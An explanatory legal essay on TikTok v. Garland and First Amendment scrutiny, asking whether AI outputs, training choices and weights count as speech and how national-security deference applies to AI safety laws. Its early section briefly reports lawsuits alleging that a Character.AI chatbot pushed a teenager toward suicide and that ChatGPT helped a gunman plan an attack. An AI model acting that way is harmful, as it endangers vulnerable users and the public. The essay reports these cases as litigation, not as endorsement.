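# TikTok v. Garland and the Regulation of AI on National-Security Grounds

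## How courts review laws that burden speech

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required the video app TikTok to leave Chinese control or stop operating in the United States. TikTok and a group of its users had argued that the law violated the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". AI companies now raise the same objection to laws that regulate them, and governments sometimes respond, as the government did with TikTok, that national security is at stake. How much the decision helps a government in such a dispute depends on the Court's reasoning, which relies on tests that American judges have developed over several decades for laws that burden speech.

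The First Amendment restrains the federal and state governments, not private companies. Judges have never read it as a ban on every law that touches speech. They first ask whether a law burdens anything that counts as speech. Building a car engine does not count, so a law about car engines needs only a rational purpose to survive. If the law does burden speech, judges ask whether it does so because of the speech's content or for some unrelated reason, and the answer determines how strong a justification the government needs. Lawyers therefore say that the First Amendment *covers* any activity that counts as speech but *protects* it only where the government's justification falls short.

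### Whether AI counts as speech

An AI developer can argue that the First Amendment covers a model's outputs (the text and images it produces), the decisions that went into building it, or its weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model). US courts have settled little of this, and the clearest recent ruling concerns computer code for 3D-printing guns.

The case for protecting outputs is the most intuitive, since chatbots produce language that people read. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the right to receive information, which lets Americans encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves. The digital-rights group EFF warns that without any protection for outputs, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, want the government to restrict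 the release of dangerous models, but they too expect courts to protect outputs, as the speech of the person who used the model to make them. They doubt that courts will give the model speech rights of its own.

The weak point in this argument is that users have limited control over what a chatbot says. A painter directs every brush stroke, but a chatbot may give an answer that nobody intended, and intention is part of what makes an act expression. Someone who accidentally drops a flag into a fire, for example, isn't engaging in speech the way a protester who burns one is. Mark and Scher think a court would probably reject this objection when a person uses a chatbot as a tool, but they concede that the objection becomes stronger as AI systems act with less direction from their users.

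The first court to consider whether a chatbot's words are protected speech left the question open. Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, alleging that its chatbots had pushed her teenage son to kill himself. The makers asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 the judge rejected their argument "at least for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025). The judge let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words but declined to hold at that stage that the words were protected speech, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The case then settled without a definitive answer (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*,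 2026). In a pending dispute over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Developers can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that their design choices are expression. In that 2024 case, the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression, at least sometimes. Bartholdi extends that reasoning to a developer's choice of training data, the objectives it trains a model to pursue, and the guardrails that keep the model from answering certain requests. The analogy fits when a company trains its chatbot not to praise terrorists, which is an editorial decision much like a newspaper's. But many of a model's answers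 don't result from any decision about the subject in question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, and *The Listener's First Amendment* describes how the judge in Garcia's case relied on it.

Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them in ordinary programming languages, but not weights, because nobody uses trillions of parameters to tell another person anything. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and cite a 1999 appeals ruling on encryption exports as having denied it protection. They overstate that ruling, since the judges expressed no opinion on object code, as the Third Circuit noted in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software for unlocking DVDs,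 another appeals court presumed that the First Amendment covers object code too when programmers use it to communicate with each other.

*Defense Distributed* involved a company of that name that publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who lack a manufacturer's license or registration. In February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears cases from New Jersey, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover purely functional code. Code is not covered merely because it can communicate something, just as robbing a bank is not speech even though it can teach someone how to rob one. Judges must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what purpose the code serves and what, if anything, it conveys.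 The company lost because its complaint contained too few facts to answer those questions.

This approach would probably treat model weights differently depending on how they are used. A company that loads weights onto its own servers to run a chatbot is instructing a machine. Researchers who publish weights so that colleagues can study what a network has learned have a better claim to protection, though they would still need to show that the file conveys something to the people who download it. The approach may not last, because Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, 2026, and the Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) listed no decision a week later.

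### Content-based and content-neutral laws

Once a court finds that a law burdens speech, it decides whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law targets speech for its topic, idea or message, while a content-neutral law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to what is said. This distinction helps courts detect censorship. Judges treat content-based laws with much more suspicion because a government that wants to remove an idea from public debate will usually do it by regulating content.

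*Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2015 case about a town's rules for outdoor signs, describes two ways a law can be content based. One is that the law is content based on its face, meaning that its own words single out speech by subject or message. For example, one state banned picketing outside people's homes but exempted peaceful labor picketing. A police officer would have had to read the placards to know whether the picketers were breaking the law.

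A law with neutral wording can also be content based because of its justification. This happens when the government cannot justify the law without referring to what the speech says, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message. Suppose a town bans all loudspeakers in its park, and the council's minutes show that members voted for the ban because they disliked the speeches at a recent rally. The ban is content based even though its text mentions no topic. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that New York City's guideline on amplified sound at concerts in Central Park was content neutral. The city wanted to control noise and ensure decent sound quality, and those reasons applied to any band regardless of what it sang.

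### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in First Amendment law. A court applying it proceeds as follows:

1. It presumes that the law is unconstitutional and puts the burden of proof on the government.
2. It asks whether the law serves a compelling interest, one of the highest importance.
3. It asks whether the law is narrowly tailored to that interest. The Congressional Research Service, in its summary *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), describes this as a requirement to use the least restrictive means: if a law that restricted less speech would do the job, the government loses.

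The picketing law failed this sort of inquiry in 1980. The state said it wanted to protect the peace of the home, but labor picketers disturb a household as much as other picketers do, so exempting them had nothing to do with that purpose.

Content-neutral laws usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which a court asks:

1. Does the law advance an important government interest? (It need not be a compelling one.)
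2. Is that interest unrelated to suppressing speech?
3. Would the government achieve its aim less effectively without the law?
4. Does the law avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary?

A law has to pass every step, and some laws fail. But the wording of the third and fourth questions, which comes from three Supreme Court decisions, leaves legislatures a good deal of room.

### Cable television and the forecasts of Congress

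The two Supreme Court decisions named *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* gave intermediate scrutiny the form that courts now apply to communications technology. The standard has roots in a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. The *Turner* cases concerned a 1992 law that required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Cable operators controlled the wire into most American homes, and Congress feared that they would drop local stations. Those stations would then lose viewers and advertising and might close, so households without cable would have less free television. The cable companies argued that choosing channels is an editorial choice and that Congress was making it for them.

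In *Turner I* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that rules requiring cable systems to carry local broadcast stations burdened speech, but found them content neutral because a station's right to carriage did not depend on what it broadcast. The Court also rejected the argument that singling out cable required strict scrutiny. Laws that favor some speakers over others call for strict scrutiny when the preference reflects a preference about content, but not when a special characteristic of the speaker justifies the difference. The Court found such a characteristic in cable operators' control of the wire into subscribers' homes.

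The Court still had to consider whether the danger was real. Congress had made a predictive judgment, a forecast of future harm based on incomplete evidence, and nobody could observe how many stations would close without the rules. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts must give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", since lawmakers often have to act before complete evidence exists. But he also required the government to show that the harms were real and not merely conjectural. The justices thought the evidence was too thin to decide and sent the case back for more.

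The case returned three years later with a much larger record, and in *Turner II* the Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. Kennedy's passage on deference had fallen one vote short of a majority in 1994, but a majority adopted it in 1997. Judges had to decide whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, regardless of whether they would have made the same forecast. This deference has limits, as the three-year delay for more evidence suggests, but it lets a government win without proving that the harm it fears would have occurred.

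### Why the least restrictive means is not required

The third decision is *Ward*, the Central Park case. New York required performers at the park's bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and sound technician. Rock Against Racism, which held concerts there, objected that the city could have limited noise by gentler methods, such as a volume cap. An appeals court agreed and struck the rule down because the city had not chosen the least intrusive method.

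In *Ward*, the Supreme Court reversed, holding that a content-neutral rule is sufficiently tailored if it promotes a substantial interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it, and if it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A challenger who faces intermediate scrutiny therefore cannot win merely by naming a better policy. Someone can nearly always imagine a slightly milder rule after the fact, and if that were enough to defeat a law, judges would end up deciding how the city runs its concerts. The Supreme Court applied *Ward*'s wording to TikTok. The Congressional Research Service's summary uses an older phrase, under which the restriction must be "no greater than is essential", but this does not require the mildest effective rule.

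### What is at stake for an AI law

Frontier AI safety laws, which apply to the most capable general-purpose models, typically require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents, test models for dangerous abilities and secure model weights against theft. Some proposals would also require government approval before a developer trains or releases a model.

Many of the harms that such laws address have not happened. Under intermediate scrutiny, a legislature can defend a law with a reasonable forecast and substantial evidence, and it need not show that a milder rule would have failed. Under strict scrutiny, it must prove its case and show that every less restrictive alternative the company proposes would be inadequate, which is very hard to do for a catastrophe that has never happened. The two sides therefore often fight hardest over which test applies.

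In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a disclosure provision in a Colorado law. The provision required social media companies to tell minors about the supposed health effects of using their services. The judge found that the trade association NetChoice would probably show that the provision failed strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025).

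Elon Musk's company xAI has so far failed to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets, according to Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026). In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the suit proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order, in which the judge criticized xAI for offering "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI has appealed.

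The level of scrutiny does not determine the outcome of every case. Before TikTok's challenge reached the Supreme Court, an appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

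## TikTok v. Garland: why the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny

The Supreme Court reached the same result under a less demanding standard, holding that the law called for no more than intermediate scrutiny. The Court's reasons depend a good deal on how Congress wrote the law, which restricts TikTok because of who controls it and does not regulate what its videos may contain.

### What the Act prohibits

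President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (the Act) on April 24, 2024. The Act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bars anyone in the United States from distributing, maintaining or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application" through an app store, or from providing the internet hosting that lets others do so. A company that violates it can owe up to $5,000 for every US user who gets or updates the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million US users, so an app store that kept carrying it could in theory have faced a penalty of $850 billion. The Act gives the government no power to pursue users.

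The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Congress named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, in the text of the Act, together with their subsidiaries and any successor that a foreign adversary controls. No official had to make a finding about them. For other apps Congress created a general designation process, which has several conditions:

1. The company runs a website or app where people create accounts, post content and view what other users have posted, and it has more than 1,000,000 monthly active users.
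2. A foreign adversary controls the company. This includes any company with its headquarters in an adversary country, and any company in which people or firms from such a country own at least 20 percent.
3. The President determines that the app presents a significant threat to national security. Before doing so, the President must give public notice and send Congress a public report that explains the concern and lists what the owner would have to sell.

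Apps whose primary purpose is to let people post product, business or travel reviews are exempt from this process.

The prohibitions begin 270 days after an app's designation. Because Congress designated TikTok in the Act itself, TikTok's deadline was January 19, 2025. The President could extend it once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well under way and that binding agreements were in place.

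A company can escape the prohibitions through a qualified divestiture. The President must find that the sale ends the foreign adversary's control of the app and rules out any continuing operational relationship between the app's US business and its former affiliates in the adversary country. The Act's two examples of such a relationship are cooperation on running a content recommendation algorithm and an agreement to share data. TikTok's lawyers later used the algorithm example against the government.

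### A decision in one week

ByteDance, TikTok and a group of users challenged the Act and lost in the appeals court. On December 16, 2024, they asked the Supreme Court to block the Act while they sought further review. Two days later the justices agreed to hear the case. They heard argument on January 10, 2025, and ruled on January 17, two days before the deadline. All nine voted to uphold the Act, as the Supreme Court case record shows. The opinion is *per curiam*, meaning the Court issued it without naming an author.

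TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of January 18 and began restoring service the next day. President Trump took office on January 20 and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The dispute eventually ended in a deal that put TikTok's US operations under a majority-American joint venture (Wang and Lee 2026, *The Exception That Persists*).

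### Whether the First Amendment applied

The justices first considered whether the First Amendment applied, since a law about who may own a company is not obviously a law about speech. The Act does not regulate the users who sued, and the only way it directly regulates TikTok and ByteDance is by requiring a sale. TikTok's lawyers could not name a case in which the Court had treated a rule about corporate control as a direct regulation of expression, and the justices hesitated to do so here.

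TikTok's better argument was that the Act disproportionately burdened people engaged in expression, which can bring even a law aimed at non-expressive conduct under the First Amendment. The government did not contest that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so the Act amounted to a ban. The Court accepted that banning a platform of TikTok's size would burden its users' expression "in a non-trivial way". But it also saw reasons to treat the Act differently from earlier laws of this kind. The Act concerns a foreign government that Congress regards as an adversary, and several causal steps separate an order to sell a company from a loss of speech in the United States.

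Justice Elena Kagan had pressed that last point at oral argument in the Supreme Court. She suggested that ByteDance, as a foreign company, had no First Amendment rights to assert. TikTok did, but the Act left it free to "go find the best available algorithm" like any other American company. In her view, the effects on TikTok were severe but incidental. TikTok's lawyer, Noel Francisco, replied that TikTok wanted to use ByteDance's algorithm because it produced the mix of videos TikTok preferred to show.

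The Court did not settle this disagreement. It said it had never set out a clear framework for laws that burden speech in this indirect way, and it assumed "without deciding" that the First Amendment applied. Judges often make such an assumption when the party it favors would lose anyway. A government defending a similar law can therefore still argue that forcing the sale of a communications platform raises no First Amendment question.

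Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the Court should have decided, rather than assumed, that the Act implicated the First Amendment, because earlier cases left "no doubt" that it did. TikTok selects and arranges videos, which the Court had treated as expression in *Moody* six months earlier. The Act barred everyone from distributing the result in the United States unless ByteDance sold TikTok, and even after a sale TikTok could not work with ByteDance on the algorithm. Sotomayor added that the Act affected video makers' right to associate with their preferred publisher. She joined the rest of the opinion. Her position is the more natural reading of *Moody*, and the Court did not answer it directly. The Court's doubts were about how indirectly a rule on ownership affects speech, which *Moody* did not address.

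The Court assumed only that the First Amendment applied. It decided the level of scrutiny, rejecting TikTok's arguments for strict scrutiny and concluding that "[n]o more than intermediate scrutiny is in order." The appeals court had done roughly the opposite, deciding that the First Amendment applied and assuming that strict scrutiny did.

### Neutral wording

To choose the level of scrutiny, the Court first looked at the Act's text. The provisions that apply to TikTok restrict it because a foreign adversary controls it, and they stop applying once that control ends. They do not single out speech by subject, as a picketing ban that exempted labor disputes had done, or by function, as the Court thought a ban on material support for terrorist groups had done in an earlier case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*.

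The Court also relied on the fact that TikTok could not avoid the Act by changing its speech. The deadline would still have applied if TikTok had removed every political video, while a buyer with no ties to China could have kept showing every existing video.

If a speaker cannot escape a law by changing what it says, that suggests the law is neutral, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose a legislature dislikes a newspaper's editorials and passes a law closing that newspaper by name. The newspaper could not save itself by printing different editorials, yet the law would be censorship. To catch such a law, a court must also look at the legislature's reasons for passing it.

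TikTok's best argument about the text concerned the exemption for review sites. To apply it, an official has to look at what an app's users write about, and a site for hotel reviews is treated better than a site for political debate. Francisco told the justices that this made the whole Act content based. The Court declined to decide whether the exemption was content based, because it had limited the case to an as-applied challenge, which considers only the law's effect on those who sued. The exemption is part of the general designation process, but Congress had designated TikTok by name, so TikTok would have faced the same ban without the exemption.

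That answer resolves TikTok's argument, but the first company that a President designates under the general process could still argue that it is covered only because of the subjects its users discuss. The Congressional Research Service reports that trial courts have disagreed about whether similar exemptions in state social media laws are content based.

### A reason unrelated to content

The Court next considered the government's stated justification, which was to keep China from collecting sensitive data about TikTok's US users. The Court called this rationale "decidedly content agnostic" and compared it to New York's wish to control noise in Central Park. If Americans used TikTok only to exchange recipes, the app could still collect their locations and phone contacts, and the government would have the same reason to worry about where that information went.

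The Court chose the test before considering whether the worry was justified. These are separate questions, because a reason can be content neutral even if the evidence for it is poor.

### Singling out one company

TikTok also objected that Congress had singled out one speaker by name. Judges distrust such laws because a legislature can suppress a message by restricting the people who express it. Wang and Lee argue that the Act's focus on TikTok and other apps under foreign control should itself have triggered strict scrutiny.

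The Court's precedents do not require strict scrutiny for every speaker-based restriction, since *Turner I* lets a legislature single out a speaker that has some relevant special characteristic. At argument, Justice Kagan told Francisco, TikTok's lawyer, that she was not sure the Court had ever said all such restrictions trigger strict scrutiny.

TikTok's special characteristic was a foreign adversary's ability to use its control over the platform to collect vast amounts of personal data from 170 million Americans. The Court held that requiring a sale for that reason was not "a subtle means of exercising a content preference".

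The Court's reasoning about TikTok's special characteristics helps the government less than it may seem to, because it depends on the data-collection rationale. The characteristic that set TikTok apart was the same one the government said it was worried about. If a court did not believe that data was the real concern, it would have no reason to accept that characteristic as a justification for singling out TikTok, and the Act would look like a restriction on a disfavored speaker.

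### Two reasons for the same law

Besides protecting data, the government wanted to stop China from covertly using TikTok's recommendation algorithm to change what Americans see. TikTok argued that this rationale was about content, that it tainted the data-collection rationale, and that Congress would not have passed the Act without it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, also had serious doubts that the Act was content neutral.

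The Court had never decided what level of scrutiny applies to an Act of Congress with a mixed justification, meaning one that the government defends on both content-neutral and content-based grounds. At least, TikTok had not pointed to such a case. The Court did not decide it here. It assumed that the covert-manipulation rationale was content based and then applied the test implied by TikTok's own argument: would Congress have passed these provisions for the sake of data alone? The Court concluded that the record "adequately supports" the answer yes. It relied on several things:

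- A House committee's report on the bill "focuses overwhelmingly" on data collection.
- No legislator appeared to have disputed the risks of TikTok's data practices.
- The bill had "striking bipartisan support", with votes of 352–65 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate, which made the justices especially wary of taking Congress's motives apart.

The committee report gives the Court considerable support, though "overwhelmingly" is too strong. Most of the argument in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024) concerns data. It covers the information TikTok collects, the Chinese laws that can force companies to hand information over, and incidents in which ByteDance employees used TikTok data to track US citizens' locations. But the report's opening paragraph also warns that foreign adversaries can use such apps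 to "push misinformation, disinformation, and propaganda on the American public".

The report then compares the Act to the limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters, which Congress adopted to keep foreign propaganda off the air in wartime. It also cites the director of the CIA, who said China could shape what appears on TikTok to suit its leaders. The committee's web page on the bill, *The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, describes its purpose as stopping adversaries from "targeting, surveilling, and manipulating the American people".

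Some of the Act's leading supporters were more worried about content manipulation than about data. *TikTok v. Garland Opens the Door to Global Censorship* (Chander, Hans and Lee, 2025) quotes Representative Mike Gallagher, one of the Act's sponsors, who called propaganda and the control of information the "greater concern". Senator Mark Warner said content manipulation was "really concerning me the most". Two legislators can't speak for several hundred, and both worried about data too. Still, their statements make it harder to assume, as the Court had to, that Congress would have passed the same law without the concern about content manipulation.

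The votes are weaker evidence than the Court made them sound. On March 13, 2024, the House voted on a stand-alone bill, which then went to a Senate committee, according to Plural Policy's *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. The Senate never voted on that bill. Its 79–18 vote on April 23 was on an emergency spending bill into which the House had inserted the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*. The law firm Pillsbury describes the legislation as part of a foreign aid package for Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific. A senator might have voted yes to send weapons to Ukraine, regardless of their view of TikTok. The House vote is better evidence of support for the Act, but neither vote shows why members voted as they did.

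The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, passed in the same package, is better evidence for the Court's conclusion, though the opinion does not mention it in this connection. That law forbids data brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries or companies they control. Because it has nothing to do with propaganda, it suggests that many members of Congress cared about keeping data from China for its own sake. It is less clear whether they cared enough to force the sale of an app with 170 million US users.

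### Objections to the mixed-justification test

*First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, criticizes this step. It argues that any genuine content-based purpose should trigger strict scrutiny, even if Congress also had a content-neutral reason and would have acted on that reason alone. The danger is that officials who want to suppress speech can nearly always find a content-neutral reason as well.

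The comment draws on several earlier cases. In *Ward*, the Court called the government's purpose the "controlling consideration" in deciding whether a law is content neutral, a phrase the TikTok opinion leaves out. In *United States v. Eichman* (1990), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal ban on flag burning while acknowledging that the government had a legitimate interest unrelated to speech. In *Turner I*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by three other justices, wrote that the Court had never treated a permissible justification as an excuse for relying partly on an impermissible one.

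But O'Connor was dissenting from that part of the decision. The comment suggests that every justice in *Turner I* would have applied strict scrutiny if Congress had had a content-based purpose, but the majority did not go that far. It thought the supposed content-based purpose was little more than speculation, so it did not need to decide what would follow from a real one. *Eichman* supports the comment's argument better. Together, these cases make the Court's approach look new and somewhat inconsistent with its past practice, though they don't show that a binding rule forbade it.

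The comment also overstates the decision when it says the Court held that a content-based law can receive intermediate scrutiny if Congress would have passed it anyway. The Court expressly left open the standard for laws with mixed justifications. It found that TikTok lost even under the test TikTok proposed, but it did not say that test was correct. A challenger in a later case could propose a stricter one, such as the rule O'Connor favored. The Congressional Research Service takes a middle view, writing that the decision "suggests" that a law with neutral wording and a neutral justification may remain content neutral even if some members of Congress cite content-based reasons.

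Chander and his co-authors fear that legislators will now attach a data-security goal to any law meant to control online speech. They could almost always do so, because nearly every website gathers information about its visitors. A goal added for show would fail if judges seriously tested whether Congress would have passed the law for that goal alone. But the Court read the evidence generously. It asked only whether the record adequately supported its conclusion, and it treated a lopsided vote as a reason not to look closely at motives. Both choices could help a legislature defend a popular bill that censors speech.

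### The algorithm clause

The Act's text is the strongest challenge to the claim that Congress would have passed it for data alone. A qualified divestiture must end any cooperation with ByteDance on "the operation of a content recommendation algorithm", which the Act lists separately from data sharing. The users who sued argued that the data-collection rationale could not explain the algorithm requirement. If Congress had been worried only about data, a ban on sharing data would seem to have been enough.

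The Court answered that cooperation on the algorithm is hard to separate from data sharing in practice. ByteDance trains the algorithm in China on user data it collects. According to the government, the company had refused to agree to stop collecting US users' data or sending it to China to train the algorithm, and officials would have had trouble monitoring what ByteDance and TikTok shared with each other. Cooperation on the algorithm would therefore tend to keep US users' data flowing to China.

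The House committee had reasoned similarly about Project Texas, TikTok's plan to store US users' data in the United States with a trusted third party. Engineers in China would have kept updating the algorithm and the app's source code, and the committee wrote that they would have needed US data to do so. The committee also warned that code written in China could contain backdoors.

The data-collection rationale explains much of the clause, but probably not all of it. Suppose an American buyer ran TikTok on its own servers and paid ByteDance to advise it on what kinds of videos to recommend, without giving ByteDance any user data or access to the code. The clause appears to forbid this arrangement. Concern about data collection justifies forbidding it only on the theory that officials could not trust the two companies to keep to its terms. A wish to keep China from influencing what Americans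 watch explains the prohibition much more simply.

The Court set out to ask whether Congress would have passed the provisions for the sake of data alone, but on the algorithm clause it answered a slightly different question. It explained how the clause serves data security and found that justification "sufficient to sustain" the provisions. The explanation makes it plausible that a Congress concerned only with data would have included the clause, but it does not show that such a Congress would have, because a rule can serve a purpose without having been written for it.

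Wang and Lee go further and argue that the clause makes at least part of the Act content based. They say the Court treated the concern about recommendations as a concern about data and ignored any of it that was not. They are right that recommendation is an editorial activity, as *Moody* held for some platforms. But the clause is better evidence of a content-based purpose than of content-based wording, because it does not favor one kind of recommendation over another. TikTok could have built its own algorithm that showed the same videos. Justice Amy Coney Barrett put it to Francisco that the government "doesn't even care what content that displays, cat videos or whatever".

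A ruling against the clause might not have saved TikTok. Under the Act's severability provision, if one part is invalid, other parts that can work without it are unaffected. A court could therefore have struck out the reference to algorithms and left in place the ban on foreign control and data sharing.

### How far the holding reaches

The Court said its analysis should be understood as "narrowly focused" because the case involved new technologies and it had had little time to consider them. It recalled Justice Felix Frankfurter's advice, from a 1944 case about the legal problems raised by the airplane and the radio, that judges should take care not to "embarrass the future".

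The ruling is also limited because the Court decided only whether the Act was constitutional as applied to TikTok, ByteDance and the users who sued. Others can still bring their own challenges. According to the Congressional Research Service, for example, if the government sued an app store or hosting company for carrying TikTok, the defendant could argue that enforcement violated its own First Amendment rights.

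The Court's most important limit was its emphasis on the "inherent narrowness" of its holding. It observed that collecting and analyzing data is common practice and would not by itself justify treating one company differently. TikTok's scale, its susceptibility to a foreign adversary's control, and the large amount of sensitive data it gathers together justified different treatment here. A law aimed at any other speaker "would by necessity entail a distinct inquiry and separate considerations".

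Lower courts can still use the opinion's method, including its treatment of neutral wording and its inquiry into what Congress would have done. But a government that singles out another company can't rely on *TikTok* alone. It must identify a feature of that company, unrelated to what the company says, that justifies the different treatment.

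## TikTok v. Garland: deference to predictions about China, and the fit of the remedy

After choosing intermediate scrutiny, the Court had to decide whether the Act survived it. TikTok did not dispute that the government has an important interest in keeping China from collecting the personal data of tens of millions of Americans. It argued that China was unlikely to use the app for that purpose, and that Congress could have addressed the risk with a milder measure than a forced sale.

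### The evidence about data and China

TikTok collects a great deal of information. A draft of its proposed security agreement with the government listed users' content, their phone contacts and calendars, and behavioral data including "keystroke patterns and rhythms". The House committee, citing press reports, added precise locations and the content of private messages. *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruling that TikTok was appealing, also cited the company's privacy policy, which allows it to collect faceprints and voiceprints and to infer further facts about its users.

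Some of the data concerns people who have never used TikTok. If a user lets the app read their phone's contact list, TikTok can access everything stored there, including names, photos, job titles and any notes the user has written.

TikTok replied that the current version of the app only estimates users' locations, and that it reads contact lists only with permission and anonymizes them. The D.C. Circuit thought these details did not address the government's main concern. TikTok admitted that it collected a lot of data, and officials feared that China could use the data to track federal employees, compile files for blackmail and spy on companies.

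The Chinese government could get the data without hacking ByteDance. A 2015 national security law requires Chinese citizens and companies to support the security authorities, and a 2017 cybersecurity law requires Chinese companies to give the government full access to their data. The US government also told the court that ByteDance had an internal Communist Party committee, which in 2022 was headed by the company's chief editor and included at least 138 employees at the Beijing office.

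China had collected data on Americans in bulk before. According to US officials, it took "reams" of personal data from the federal government's personnel office, stole financial data on 147 million people from a credit-reporting agency, and "almost certainly" took health data on nearly 80 million people from an insurer. It also bought large data sets and invested in companies that held Americans' health and genetic information.

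The evidence about TikTok itself was weaker but still troubling. Former employees said that TikTok staff shared US user data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access, and that the ByteDance subsidiary running the US platform had several times approved sending US data to China. The record showed that China had the legal power to get this data and had long wanted similar data, but not that it had ever used ByteDance to get it. The Supreme Court did not find that it had, and upheld the Act while accepting that this might not have happened yet.

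The government had also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers were not allowed to see, but the Court said it relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, because people normally have a right to see the evidence against them so they can rebut it. Relying on the public record also lets anyone check what persuaded the justices, which makes the case a better guide for later disputes than a ruling based on secret intelligence would have been.

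### The failed negotiations

Before Congress acted, the executive branch spent years looking for a solution that would leave ByteDance in charge. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, made up of agency heads who review foreign acquisitions, began questioning ByteDance in 2019. In August 2020 it concluded that TikTok could not sufficiently address its concerns, and President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell. ByteDance and TikTok sued. In February 2021 the D.C. Circuit paused the case so that the new Biden administration could review the matter and negotiate.

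TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls over the next two years, along with nine written presentations. It made its final offer in August 2022, with three main parts:

- A separate US subsidiary would run TikTok's sensitive operations, and the government would have to approve its key managers.
- ByteDance would lose access to most personal data about US users, except under limited procedures. It could still receive public posts, some defined categories of data, and data that users had agreed to share.
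- Oracle, an American cloud-computing company, would store the data and inspect TikTok's source code. In certain circumstances the government could order TikTok to shut down temporarily.

Officials decided this was not enough. Some US data would still go to China, and ByteDance's executives would still direct the US business. The government also doubted it could detect violations and did not trust ByteDance to comply. TikTok carried out parts of the plan anyway, but the two sides never signed an agreement.

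### Whether China would use TikTok to spy

TikTok told the justices that China was unlikely to force it to hand over data because China had more effective ways to gather intelligence. This argument has some merit, since the thefts that the U.S. government cited as proof that China wants data also show that China can get data without TikTok. But China has taken records from a personnel office, a credit agency and an insurer, so it evidently doesn't stop at one source, and TikTok could supply data that the others could not, such as a person's current location and social contacts.

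The Court asked whether the government's conclusion that China *might* use ByteDance to obtain the data was at least a "reasonable inference" from substantial evidence, and it held that TikTok had given no basis for thinking otherwise. Because the Court did not try to estimate the probability, the government had a much easier question to answer. A 10 percent chance that China would exploit the data might justify concern, and an argument that the chance is really 5 percent would not make the concern unreasonable.

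The Court also came close to placing the burden on TikTok. *Turner I* required the government to show that its fears were real, but in *TikTok* the justices faulted the challengers for not showing that the inference was unreasonable. The difference may not have affected the result, because the government had put a good deal of evidence on the record. It would matter more if a government had little evidence and asked the challenger to disprove a forecast.

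### Two reasons to defer

The Court combined two kinds of deference that rest on different justifications. The first, deference to a legislature's predictive judgments, comes from the *Turner* cases. Those cases concerned local television stations, so their reasoning does not depend on a foreign threat.

The Court also relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a case about support for terrorist groups, for the idea that judges should respect the government's "informed judgment" on national security and foreign policy. Information about a foreign adversary's intentions is hard to obtain, and judges have little experience assessing it. This deference extends to the executive branch, which employs the intelligence officers, as well as to Congress. The Court moved from Congress's forecasts to "the Government's" judgment within a few sentences and did not say how much weight it gave each.

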